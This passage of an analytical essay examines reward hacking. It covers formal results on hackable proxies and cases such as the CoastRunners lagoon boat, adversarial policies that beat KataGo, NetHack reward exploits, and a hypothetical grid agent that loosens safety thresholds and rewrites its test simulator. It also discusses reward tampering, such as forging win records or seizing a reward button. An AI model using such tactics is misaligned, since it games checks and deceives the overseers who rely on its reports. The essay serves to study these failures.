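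Nguyen argues that crude scores do less harm in games because players can leave. Someone who dislikes poker can play tennis instead, but a student can't opt out of a grade point average. He also recognizes that some players aren't free to leave, because basketball may be their only way out of poverty. The rules are just as clear for these players, but they are less protected from the harm a crude score can do.

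Value capture is not itself reward hacking, because a captured person need not be exploiting any gap between the measure and the aim. But she may no longer see a gap, which is a problem for the resistance claim. A teacher who has come to believe that test scores are the point of teaching could notice an exploit and see no reason to refuse it.

### Chess as both game and practice

Chess is one of MacIntyre's main examples of a practice, and it is also a game in Suits's sense, since players accept unnecessary obstacles in order to play. So it makes no sense to treat games and practices as separate categories and ask in which one rewards work.

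Chess fits MacIntyre's account awkwardly in one respect. He writes that practices never have goals "fixed for all time", and mentions painting and physics, but checkmate has been the goal of chess for centuries. Chess still seems to count as a practice if we separate the win condition from players' ideas of good chess, which have changed a great deal. In the mid-nineteenth century, many leading players admired headlong attacks and generous sacrifices. Wilhelm Steinitz later argued for patiently accumulating small advantages, and much of what he taught became standard.

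Good play is closely related to the win condition but is not the same thing. A player can win despite a blunder because her opponent overlooked it, or play well and still lose to someone stronger. No rule states the difference, but the rules imply part of it. Perfect play by both sides from a given position always leads to the same result, either a win for one particular player or a draw. A move that turns a won position into a drawn one is therefore a mistake, whatever anyone thinks of it. Computers have worked out the result for every chess position with seven pieces or fewer. In those positions, a designer could reward a program for avoiding mistakes without consulting a grandmaster.

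Chess players usually mean more by good play than preserving the result that perfect play would give. In a drawn position, one move may be difficult for a human opponent to answer while another leads to an easy draw. A table of perfect results lists both moves as draws. Judging which is better requires knowing something about the opponent, and perhaps also having a view about what makes chess worth playing.

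Judgments of beauty depend on the win condition too, but less directly. Nguyen notes that people call some chess moves elegant or lovely, and call some effective play ugly. His example of an elegant move is one that escapes a trap and puts pressure on the opponent at the same time. Without a win condition there would be nothing to admire in a queen sacrifice, which can be beautiful because it leads to checkmate. Nguyen thinks that clear goals make this sort of beauty easier to see, which is why people can more easily point out an elegant chess move than an elegant act of governance. But when two sacrifices win equally surely, players may still admire only one of them.

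The rules of chess settle some questions of fair conduct and leave others to the players. The international federation's laws forbid players to distract or annoy an opponent, and an arbiter decides whether humming counts. The laws allow someone in a hopeless position to play on for an hour against a nervous child, hoping the child will run out of time. Spectators may think less of a player who wins this way, but the win still counts.

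Activities without winners also combine standards that can be looked up with standards that require judgment. Anyone with a dictionary can check whether the girl with the tablet has spelled "necessary" correctly, but her teachers have to judge whether she is becoming a confident writer.

The useful contrast is therefore between two kinds of standard, and one activity can contain both. Some standards are mechanical, so anybody who knows the rules and the facts will reach the same answer. Others need the judgment of people who know the activity, and those people may revise the standards as they go. A designer has to ask which of these standards the reward should serve. Rewarding wins suits a designer building a strong chess program, but the rules of chess don't define success for a program meant to teach chess or compose beautiful chess problems.

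### Insiders and outsiders

Standards that need judgment give power to the people who judge. MacIntyre writes that people who lack experience of a practice are "incompetent" as judges of its internal goods. This is plausible for Bartók's quartets, but a guild that wanted to keep strangers out could make the same claim. If the members of a profession admit only people like themselves, those they turn away never get the experience that would entitle them to object.

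MacIntyre's account does offer some protection. Someone who isn't a painter can become a competent judge of painting by learning systematically what painters have to teach. MacIntyre also counts justice among the virtues that practices require, and justice means judging people's merit by "uniform and impersonal standards". A professor who grades students on their blue eyes or dandruff violates those standards, and his colleagues would see that he was being unfair. They would be much less likely to notice a prejudice that they all shared and sincerely took for good taste.

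Vagueness by itself is less worrying. Hart pointed out that even a very general standard, such as a "fair rate" for a vital service, has indisputable cases at both extremes. Practitioners can often make a vague standard more precise by agreeing on examples. But most real cases lie between the extremes, where a biased judge is hard to catch.

Explicit measures can protect outsiders from such a judge. An unknown teenager who beats a grandmaster has won, even if every expert in the room thinks the teenager plays ugly chess. A patient who can't assess a surgeon's judgment can at least read a table of survival rates. Nguyen, drawing on the historian Theodore Porter, agrees that metrics let people who are far apart communicate quickly. Metrics can do this because they leave out whatever takes context or expertise to understand, which includes much of what experts care about. Prospect reports that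 Nguyen thinks transparency trades off against trust. Measures that the public can understand help to check incompetence and corruption, but they can also lead experts to pursue the measure instead of using their best judgment.

Hart recognized a similar need in law, for rules that people can safely apply to themselves without first asking an official. Fuller's man with the blanket illustrates this need, although Fuller used him to make the opposite point. The judge who fines him may understand the law's purpose, but the man could have read the whole law and found nothing against lying awake on a bench.

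## When a proxy cannot be gamed

Survival rates can pull surgeons away from their best judgment, and candy can fail to make a child love chess, but some proxies hold up better. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied mathematically whether any proxy is safe to maximize, however hard a program tries. They found that almost none is, but their result also shows why rewarding a win is unusual.

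### A definition and a coin toss

The definition compares a proxy with the true reward, which would measure exactly what the designers want. The two are hackable over a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Otherwise, they are unhackable. A switch that raises the proxy but leaves the true reward unchanged does not make them hackable. Skalse and colleagues count a harmful switch even if a learning program would never make it, because nobody can reliably predict which policies a training run will pass through.

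Suppose a designer wants a program to win a computer game but rewards it for the points it scores along the way. The program can follow one of three policies. Weak wins 30 percent of its games and averages 5 points, Middling wins 60 percent and averages 8, and Strong wins 90 percent and averages 10. Any switch that raises the average score also raises the win rate, so points are an unhackable proxy for winning over these three policies.

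Now suppose the program tosses a weighted coin before each game, playing Strong 52 percent of the time and Weak the other 48 percent. It wins 0.52 × 90 + 0.48 × 30 = 61.2 percent of its games and averages 0.52 × 10 + 0.48 × 5 = 7.6 points. Middling wins 60 percent but averages 8 points. Switching from the coin to Middling therefore raises the average points but lowers the win rate, so the points have become hackable.

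Middling is halfway between Weak and Strong in wins but three-fifths of the way in points. So any coin that picks Strong more than 50 but less than 60 percent of the time, not just 52, will win more often than Middling and score fewer points. Wins and points would rank every coin the same way against Middling only if Middling averaged 7.5 points, which is halfway between Weak and Strong.

### What the theorem leaves

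The general proof uses the same trick. It starts with two non-constant rewards that are unhackable over all policies, including those that toss a coin at the start and remember the result. One policy is then best under both rewards, and another is worst under both. For any third policy, some mix of the best and worst policies earns the same true reward, and some mix earns the same proxy reward. If these mixes differ, the mix halfway between them does better than the third policy on one reward and worse on the other, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards are unhackable. The two mixes must therefore coincide for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies alike.

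Many learning programs use stationary policies, which choose each action based only on the current situation and so can't remember an earlier coin toss. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent in a hallway. If it could toss a coin once and then always go left or always go right, it would reach one end. With a stationary policy, it has to toss again at every step, so it wanders back and forth. Skalse and colleagues therefore needed a different argument for stationary policies, based on how often a policy takes each action in each situation. The expected reward is a weighted sum of those frequencies.

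The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set (roughly, a policy and all slight variations on it). The set of all stationary policies meets this condition. If two rewards are unhackable over such a set and neither is constant there, they rank all of its policies alike. The paper's abstract mentions only the case in which one reward is constant and omits pairs that rank all policies alike. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action.

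*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same result with a proof that is easier to picture. Each policy is a point on a map, and the expected true reward and expected proxy reward are the heights of two landscapes over that map. Wherever the steepest way up differs between the landscapes, a small step in some direction raises one reward and lowers the other. If the steepest way up is the same everywhere, both rewards rank the policies in the same order.

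It doesn't help to consider only policies that come close to maximizing the proxy, or only those that nearly always take the same action in the same situation, because both sets still contain open sets.

If the set of policies is finite, though, every true reward has a non-constant proxy that is unhackable over the set but ranks the policies differently. For example, a proxy could give Weak, Middling and Strong 5, 8 and 8 points. It never gives more points for winning less, although it gives the program no reason to move from Middling to Strong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, excluding sets whose policies all amount to mixes of the same two. With only Weak and Strong, for example, a non-constant reward must rank one above the other, so it either agrees with the true reward's ranking or reverses it.

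The policies that never randomize also form a finite set, so the theorem guarantees that an unhackable proxy exists for them, but it may not be one that any designer would think to use.

### From a small disagreement to a serious one

The hacking in this example does little harm so far. Switching from the coin to Middling lowers the win rate by 1.2 percentage points, and a program that keeps maximizing points will end up playing Strong, which also wins the most. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" because it counts complicated behavior that earns little proxy reward but a great deal of true reward, even when a program is very unlikely to learn that behavior. For example, a program learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, and that designers have usually managed to avoid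 it in practice.

A fourth policy, Farming, keeps away from the opponent and collects the same bonus over and over. It averages 40 points and wins 10 percent of its games. A program that maximizes points will switch from Strong to Farming as soon as it discovers Farming, and its win rate will fall from 90 percent to 10. Before that, the designer might see nothing wrong, because points and wins rose together as the program moved from Weak to Middling to Strong. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward similarly rose with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed.

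The theorem treats Farming and the coin toss alike, though only Farming is a concern. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition that separates them. The definition starts from a base policy, such as the way people ordinarily behave. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If Middling is the base policy, a program that ends up at Farming has hacked its reward, but one that ends up at Strong has not.

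One example is a traffic simulation with a few autonomous cars among human drivers. When people drive normally, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. The autonomous cars, trained to raise the average speed, learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then flowed freely while the drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues reduced such hacking by penalizing a program for reaching situations that the base policy rarely reaches. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the base policy had a true reward of about −73,000. Training on a proxy that prioritized the cost of insulin lowered the true reward to −599,000, but the same training with the best of their penalties raised it to about −48,000. Such a penalty would presumably discourage Farming. It might also have discouraged AlphaGo's move 37, since an excellent strategy can be as far from ordinary play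 as a bad one.

### Rewarding the win

A simpler remedy is for the designer to reward wins instead of points. Farming then earns 0.1 per game and Strong earns 0.9. No change of policy can raise the reward while lowering the wins, because the reward and the designer's aim are now the same quantity. This holds for policies that choose by coin toss, policies not yet imagined, and programs far more capable than this one. It is the strongest point in favor of the specification claim, and it follows from the definition without the theorem.

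A proxy that cannot be gamed requires the designer to define success correctly, including how much a draw is worth. Chess tournaments usually award 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw, while soccer leagues usually award 3 points and 1 point. A policy that draws every game averages 0.5 points per game under the chess system and 1 under the soccer system. A policy that wins 40 percent of its games and loses the rest averages 0.4 and 1.2. The two systems rank these policies in opposite orders, so soccer points would be a hackable proxy for success in a chess tournament, even though both systems value a win most.

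In practice, the designer can reward only recorded wins. Suppose the program finds a fifth policy, Forging, which loses every game and then changes the record to show a win.

| Policy | Games won | Average points | Wins on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 5 | 30% |
| Middling | 60% | 8 | 60% |
| Strong | 90% | 10 | 90% |
| Farming | 10% | 40 | 10% |
| Forging | 0% | 0 | 100% |

Rewarding points leads to Farming, and rewarding recorded wins leads to Forging. If the designer makes Forging impossible, the record matches the actual wins again, and Strong earns the most reward.

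### Leaving something out

Outside games, designers usually know that their reward leaves out something they value. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values each clean room equally. If she rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which she values more. If she rewards the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable over the eight possible choices of rooms, but it becomes hackable if the robot can choose among them at random. Cleaning the attic and bedroom on 60 percent of days, and nothing on the others, averages 1.2 points and 1.2 clean rooms a day, while always cleaning the attic and kitchen earns only 1 point but leaves two rooms clean.

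A robot that neglects the kitchen does not make it dirtier by working elsewhere. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a worse case, in which the robot can use up what the reward omits. The paper describes the world by a list of attributes, and the person always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The proxy covers only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as far as possible. The omitted attributes take up resources and add nothing to the proxy, so if the robot settles into a final state, it will have driven them to their minimum.

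Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, and no value can go below zero. The total is 16. As the system shifts resources toward the proxy, all four values reach 5, and the total peaks at 20. The proxy can still rise, so the system keeps going. When revenue and engagement reach 7 and the others fall to 1, the total is 16 again. When diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement are each about 7.07, and the total is about 14.1. This last shift raises the proxy by only 0.14 and lowers the total by almost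 1.9.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give exact conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The first is that, for any level of value, the possible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. This tends to be true if each further unit of an attribute is worth less, or takes more resources to produce, than the last. The second condition is that some attribute omitted from the proxy can fall low enough. When both hold, maximizing any such incomplete proxy will eventually leave the person worse off than any level she names. In the recommendation example, the floor at zero limits the damage.

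*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues more broadly that hacking is structurally inevitable when an evaluation has fewer dimensions than the true aim. The claim seems too strong if it is meant to cover every omission, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the robot can't change the attributes the proxy omits, and the proxy values the others correctly, every gain in the proxy is a real gain.

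Rewarding chess software for winning is safe partly because no sequence of moves can sacrifice anything else the designers care about for a win. The reward leaves out almost all of their values, including clean air and the money in the opponent's bank account, but chess moves can't affect these. Skalse and colleagues warn that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable if we regard it as a proxy for broad human values. This applies when the available policies can affect those values separately from the task. If the designers also want a child to enjoy losing to the program, legal moves do affect something they care about, and winning is again only a proxy for what they want.

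Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. The person rewards the attributes that matter most to her at the moment, watches what happens, and revises the list. They prove that this can keep making her better off, provided that the robot wastes no resources, works slowly enough for her to react, and doesn't interfere with her revisions. If the robot might waste resources, it could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the safest policy would be to switch it off at once.

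She could instead try to put everything she cares about into the reward from the start. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information this would take when the reward depends only on outcomes and the agent is extremely capable. They imagine a program that maintains the software for an electrical grid and is rewarded for preventing outages and passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. An engineer could correct either fault after noticing it but could not list every such fault beforehand.

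Marklund and colleagues prove a minimum for the information a safe reward must contain. It is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives the agent would need in case it can't bring that one about. The basic proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, a limitation they acknowledge. In an extension, they group outcomes that have the same value. Chess would have three groups, for wins, draws and losses. One side is checkmated in a vast number of positions, but the designer can give the value of all of them in one short rule.

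### Four features of a closed domain

Rewarding wins in chess software is safe for four reasons, which are easy to confuse because chess software has them all. The rules define success, they cover every case, the software enforces them, and the agent cannot access the scoring. A domain with all four features is closed. Many games have only some of them.

If the rules define success, the designer doesn't need a proxy, but she can still choose a bad one. For example, a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may put off an easy checkmate to take the last few pawns, even though it can make only legal moves and has no access to the scoring. The theorem about hackable rewards applies fully to chess too, because a program can vary the probabilities of legal moves in every direction. The other three features can't correct a badly chosen reward, though they do protect a good one.

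Rules cover every case only if their makers would stand by every result. Baseball's rules did not cover every case when Reddy Mack obstructed the catcher. Computer code always produces some result, so a video game can run without error and still produce a result its makers would reject, as when a speedrunner slips through a wall.

A medium enforces a rule when it makes breaking the rule impossible rather than merely forbidden. Neither the simulated stadium with a walkable infield nor the StarCraft battlefield had this protection.

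Even strict enforcement is little use if the program will later work in a different medium. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is mainly about programs that train in an inaccurate simulation. Even with exactly the right reward, this training can favor a policy that does worse in reality. The possible harm grows quickly with the length of the task. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the simulation's probabilities are never off by more than 0.001. With an effective planning horizon of 10 steps, one policy can't beat another by more than about 0.1 in the simulation and also lose to it by more than about 0.1 in reality. With 100 steps, the limit is about 10. A robot that learns to walk in simulation faces this problem, but a chess program doesn't, because chess is the same game on a screen as on a board.

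An agent can forge its score when it has access to the scoring. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses the term wireheading for manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The name comes from 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centers stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. The paper treats wireheading as a kind of reward hacking that needs its own remedy, which is to build systems whose agents cannot gain control of their reward signals.

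A computer program usually does the scoring, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that an agent may have an incentive to change either that program's code or its output. Skalse and colleagues think the line between tampering and other reward hacking is somewhat blurred, because a reward could in principle penalize tampering whose effects it can detect. That would catch Forging if the designer kept a second, accurate record of each game, but the agent might then learn to change both records.

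### Alexei and Emmy

A video game's scoring seems to be out of the player's reach simply because it is a game. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows what this impression depends on by contrasting two imaginary agents. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game that he sees only through a screen and acts on only through a controller, so he can treat the game as a function that turns button presses into pictures. Because he isn't in the game, he can think about every part of it without thinking about himself.

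Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, and is made of the same sort of material as everything else in it. She does not interact with it through a fixed set of channels. She can alter herself, perhaps in ways she will regret. Whatever measures her success is also part of that world.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic. Their main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which exchanges actions, observations and rewards with its environment from outside. If AIXI's programmers reward it by pressing a button when they like what it does, it will get more reward by taking control of the button than by working out what they want. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) have since proved that a variant of AIXI does have several of the failures commonly attributed to AIXI when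 it is used to model an agent inside its world.

Daniel Dewey proposed a solution in which the agent judges its plans by the present scoring method instead of by the reward it expects to receive later. A program that considered Forging would predict a lost game and an altered record, and a scoring method based on the game itself would give this plan no credit. Demski and Garrabrant think this removes the incentive to seize the button. But the designers still have to specify which outcomes should score well. If they tell the agent to satisfy human preferences, it may try to change those preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

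Physically, a chess program is more like Emmy, because it runs on a computer that may also hold the file containing its results. It resembles Alexei only because a layer of software passes its legal moves to the board and blocks everything else. Engineers built that layer, and the rules of chess don't require it. If engineers let the program run other commands on the machine, Forging may become possible, even though the rules still define winning the same way. Researchers can test for this by widening a game's set of actions.

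Human chess players are in Emmy's position too. A player can nudge a rook while her opponent is away from the board, consult a chess engine on a phone, or offer the arbiter money. Most players do none of these things, partly because they accept the rules for the sake of the game and partly because somebody might notice. So when a player has competed honestly for years, we learn something about how she behaves when she could cheat. A program that has played a million games without an illegal move gives us no such evidence, because it could not make one. We would learn more if it used a robot arm to play on a wooden board, where illegal moves are possible.

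## Win conditions, scores and games with a way out

Go played on a computer is about as close to a closed domain as chess. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures stones by surrounding them completely. The software refuses illegal moves. If the specification claim is right, a program trained with a reward for winning should find nothing to exploit except better ways of playing Go.

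### A stone on the fifth line

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Move 37 of the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it toward the edge. Players learn early that this move belongs on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, recalled in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that Go players suspected the operator had made a mistake. The stone turned out to support a formation in the middle of the board that helped AlphaGo win the game.

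The robot arm that flipped over its Lego block also surprised people, but it hadn't stacked the block, whereas a win at Go counts whichever line the stones are on. A later version of the program, AlphaGo Zero, taught itself over 40 days. According to Silver, it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study. Something similar happened in poker in 2017, when the program Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 on a pot of about $100. Good players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players, but have since started making them.

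A program rewarded only for winning can still disappoint people who want more than a win. Go players noticed that AlphaGo gave away points near the end of games it was winning comfortably. A win by one point earned the same reward as a win by fifty, so AlphaGo wasn't trained to protect its lead. Human players generally care about the margin, and these slack moves annoyed some of them. KataGo, a later program that many people use for practice and analysis, mostly tries to win but also gives a little weight to winning by more.

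### A win by passing

Players usually end a game of Go by agreement. When neither sees anything left to gain, both pass. They then agree on which stones are dead, meaning the opponent could capture them if play continued, and remove those stones before counting. If they disagree, they play on until the position is clear or ask a referee.

A program that trains on millions of games needs a scoring procedure that a computer can carry out alone. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, common in computer Go, each player gets a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point in a region that touches only their color. Empty regions that touch both colors score for neither player. KataGo's version first removes enemy stones, but only from territory surrounded by stones that would survive even if their owner never defended them.

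Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found that a program could win by exploiting the difference between these two ways of finishing. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Like any other player, the adversary could only place stones or pass. It secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, scattered a few weak stones there, and passed. KataGo was far ahead by human reckoning and also passed, which ended the game.

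Computer rules and human players can score the same position differently enough to change the winner, as an invented example shows. A full-sized Go board has 361 points. Suppose Black's corner covers 70 of them, Black has 10 weak stones elsewhere, and White has 45 stones. The other 236 points form one empty region that touches both colors, so neither player scores it under the computer rules. Black has 70 + 10 = 80 points. White has 45, plus 6.5 for moving second, and loses by 28.5. Two people would remove the 10 weak stones, after which White would have 45 + 236 + 10 + 6.5 = 297.5 points to Black's 70.

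The adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, choosing each move from its neural network's immediate output without examining possible continuations. Even without search, KataGo is about as strong as a top European professional. The adversary can be beaten by human amateurs, and training it took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

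Many Go players did not accept that KataGo had lost. In a LessWrong discussion, *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, one commenter pointed out that KataGo would have won under every set of rules that people use, and thought it deserved congratulations for playing the way its users would want instead of exploiting a technicality. Another suspected that the researchers had scored KataGo under different rules from those it had trained on, but withdrew the objection after checking the definitions.

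Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo lost under the rules it was "both trained and configured to use". KataGo had trained on several sets of rules, and the experiment used the most common one. Its network receives the current rules as an input, and the researchers had switched off the options that make it pass early to suit human opponents. A better reason to think KataGo made a mistake is that it stops passing early when it searches a little. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack works only up to the point where KataGo examines about eight positions per move. With more search, KataGo finds that passing would lose, so it keeps playing. If it had been aiming to win by human rules, looking ahead would have given it no reason to change its move.

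KataGo blundered, but the adversary still didn't win at Go as people play it. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) says that KataGo's safety under human rules is largely a coincidence, because it has no built-in information about how people play. Whether the adversary hacked its reward depends on what the researchers wanted. They were looking for weaknesses in KataGo, and the adversary found one. Anyone who had trained it the same way to get a strong Go player would have been badly disappointed.

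The dispute weakens the specification claim a little. The rules of Go define success, but the version people usually play relies on the two players agreeing about which stones are dead. They can normally settle a disagreement by playing on, so whether a stone is dead is much less open to opinion than the quality of a lesson. The designers still had to replace the agreement with a formula, and in unusual positions the formula gives a result that few players would accept.

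### The repair and the circular group

Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while it still had moves they defined as useful. The adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. However, passing is sometimes the best move. In one position, whichever player moved first in a corner would lose the stones there. The original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the repaired version had to move and lost by 25.5.

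They also trained a new adversary against the repaired KataGo, which found a weakness unrelated to scoring. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, slowly surrounded the ring, and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The new adversary won every game when KataGo played without search, and 72 percent of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an amateur player, learned the method and won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

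KataGo's developer began adding positions with such rings to its training in December 2022. The adversary soon won almost no games against the new versions, but after further training it won 47 percent of games against one of them, even though that version was using enough search to play at a superhuman level.

This was an ordinary loss at Go under any rules. KataGo was not reward hacking, because it earned nothing by losing its ring. The reward was right, but KataGo had not learned to win from every position. The specification claim is about whether the reward is right, and a designer who gets the reward exactly right can still end up with a program that an amateur knows how to beat.

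### The boat in the lagoon

The best-known failure in a game comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that most people think the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and used the game in an internal test of learning programs on racing games.

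Their program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to return just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20 percent more than human players on average. As an invented example, suppose the full course takes two minutes and has 30 targets, while a lap of the lagoon takes ten seconds and has three. In two minutes, the boat could complete 12 laps and hit 36 targets, six more than on the full course. Dharna and colleagues note that the layout matters as much as the reward. Without the lagoon, or with the targets in slightly different places, the same reward would probably not have led to endless circling.

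In their post for DeepMind (2020), Krakovna and colleagues use the boat to explain reward shaping, which means giving a program extra rewards along the way to make learning easier. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every situation a value, called its potential, and the reward for each step is the potential after it minus the potential before it. If later rewards count for less, the formula discounts the later potential as well. For the boat, the potential could be the percentage of the course completed. Moving from 40 to 45 percent would earn 5 points, and drifting back to 40 would lose 5. A lap of the lagoon ends where it began, so it would earn nothing. Adding these points to a reward for finishing first does not change which policy is best, though it can't guarantee that training will find that policy.

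CoastRunners is an awkward case for the specification claim because its rules arguably don't settle what counts as winning. The software keeps a score, and someone who played for the highest score would break no rule. Players understand that finishing matters more because they know what a race is. OpenAI's suggested remedies draw on the same understanding. A program could imitate human racers, get occasional feedback from a person, or learn from many other racing games that the point is usually to finish. OpenAI reported no run in which it rewarded the boat for finishing first, so we can't directly compare that reward with the score.

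The StarCraft II experiments come closer to that comparison. When the researchers rewarded damage, the agents farmed the enemy's shields by letting them regrow and damaging them again. Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shield. Destroying it at once earns 150 points, but draining the shield and letting it recover three times first earns 300. Without the rewards for damage, the agents gained nothing from this, but they learned to walk off the battlefield instead. These are the researchers' recollections rather than a controlled experiment, but they suggest that rewarding the win removes hacks like shield farming but not hacks like leaving the battlefield.

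### A goal too rare to learn from

Designers often have a good reason not to reward the win. In NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game played with typed commands, players try to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a randomly generated dungeon and carry it back to the surface. A computer can easily detect this win, which players call Ascension, so a designer could write the correct reward in one line.

But the program would learn nothing from it. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that tend to come before a reward, and if every game ends with zero, no action looks better than another. Suppose an untrained program would ascend by luck once in a billion games. At a thousand games a second, the researchers would wait about twelve days, on average, for the first success. They would then have to work out from that single example which of the program's many thousands of actions had mattered.

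Go avoids this problem because programs such as AlphaGo Zero and KataGo train against copies of themselves. One side wins almost every game, so even a program that plays badly gets a useful reward. Gleave and colleagues add that the opponent improves at the same pace, so the challenge rises gradually. NetHack has no opponent that starts out equally bad, and its dungeon is as dangerous at the start of training as at the end.

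The rules of NetHack define success as clearly as the rules of Go do, but that has not helped with training. Researchers therefore usually train NetHack programs on a proxy, the game's score, which goes up when a player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there instead of heading for the amulet.

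An easier goal does not necessarily solve the problem. In a 2024 experiment described by Dharna and colleagues, Klissarov and colleagues gave a program the task of reaching the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. They also gave it extra rewards when a language model judged that it seemed to be making progress. The program succeeded 40 percent of the time, which was unprecedented, but it did so on the first level. It hunted for a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which makes the player's character hallucinate. Every monster then appears to change into another at random, and eventually one next to the player looked like the Oracle. The software counted this as success because it checked only the symbol on the screen.

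Here the researchers had chosen a sensible goal, but the flaw was in how the software recorded it. Earlier programs had trained in the same environment without finding the trick. Klissarov and colleagues think theirs found it because the language model's guidance led it to explore more widely. A reward may therefore seem reliable for years only because no program trained on it has been good enough to exploit its flaws.

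A false record does less damage if later rewards depend on the real achievement. OpenAI researchers rewarded a program for making tools in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. The program could click on a recipe and quickly close the inventory to make a crafting table appear there without building one, and the reward counted it. But making a pickaxe requires a real table. A version that had first learned the proper steps from recordings of people's opening minutes avoided this trap. The researchers suspect that the recordings had given it a better grasp of basic gathering and crafting. Dharna and colleagues infer that once a program can reliably reach the more valuable items, it gives up the fake table because using it then loses more reward than it gains. NetHack's score doesn't protect against this kind of problem, because killing weak monsters really does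 earn points, however little it helps with the amulet.

### Running away with a wall

Hide-and-seek has a simple win condition, and programs can learn from it because one team succeeds whenever the other fails. In 2020, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams to play it in a simulated room with movable blocks, ramps and walls. They rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them.

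In an early version of the hide-and-seek game, the playing area had no boundary. The hiders used their head start to grab a piece of wall and run backward, holding it between themselves and the seekers, so the seekers never found them. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. The teams then developed the play the researchers had hoped for. The hiders blocked the doorways, and the seekers used ramps to climb over the walls.

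Then the teams began to exploit mistakes in the simulated physics. The seekers climbed onto a box and rode it across the room to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulation let an agent push itself along whether or not it was touching the ground. The hiders found that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would pass through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

It is hard to say whether riding a box breaks the rules of hide-and-seek. The seekers did find the hiders, and children who discovered a box they could ride would probably be delighted. But the researchers wanted strategies that people might try in a real room, where nobody can move a box by standing on it and pushing themselves forward. For that purpose, the specification consisted of the win condition and the physics, and the physics engine the researchers had adopted contained mistakes.

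The same thing can happen when the simulation is a learned model. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a program to dodge fireballs in a neural network's imitation of the shooting game Doom. The program learned movements that stopped the monsters from firing or put out fireballs as they formed. These movements worked only in the imitation, so a program that relied on them would fail in Doom itself.

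### The same games with their files within reach

These cases are anecdotes, and the game, the reward, the simulation and the learning method usually all differ between them. A better test would keep the game and its reward the same and change only what the program can do.

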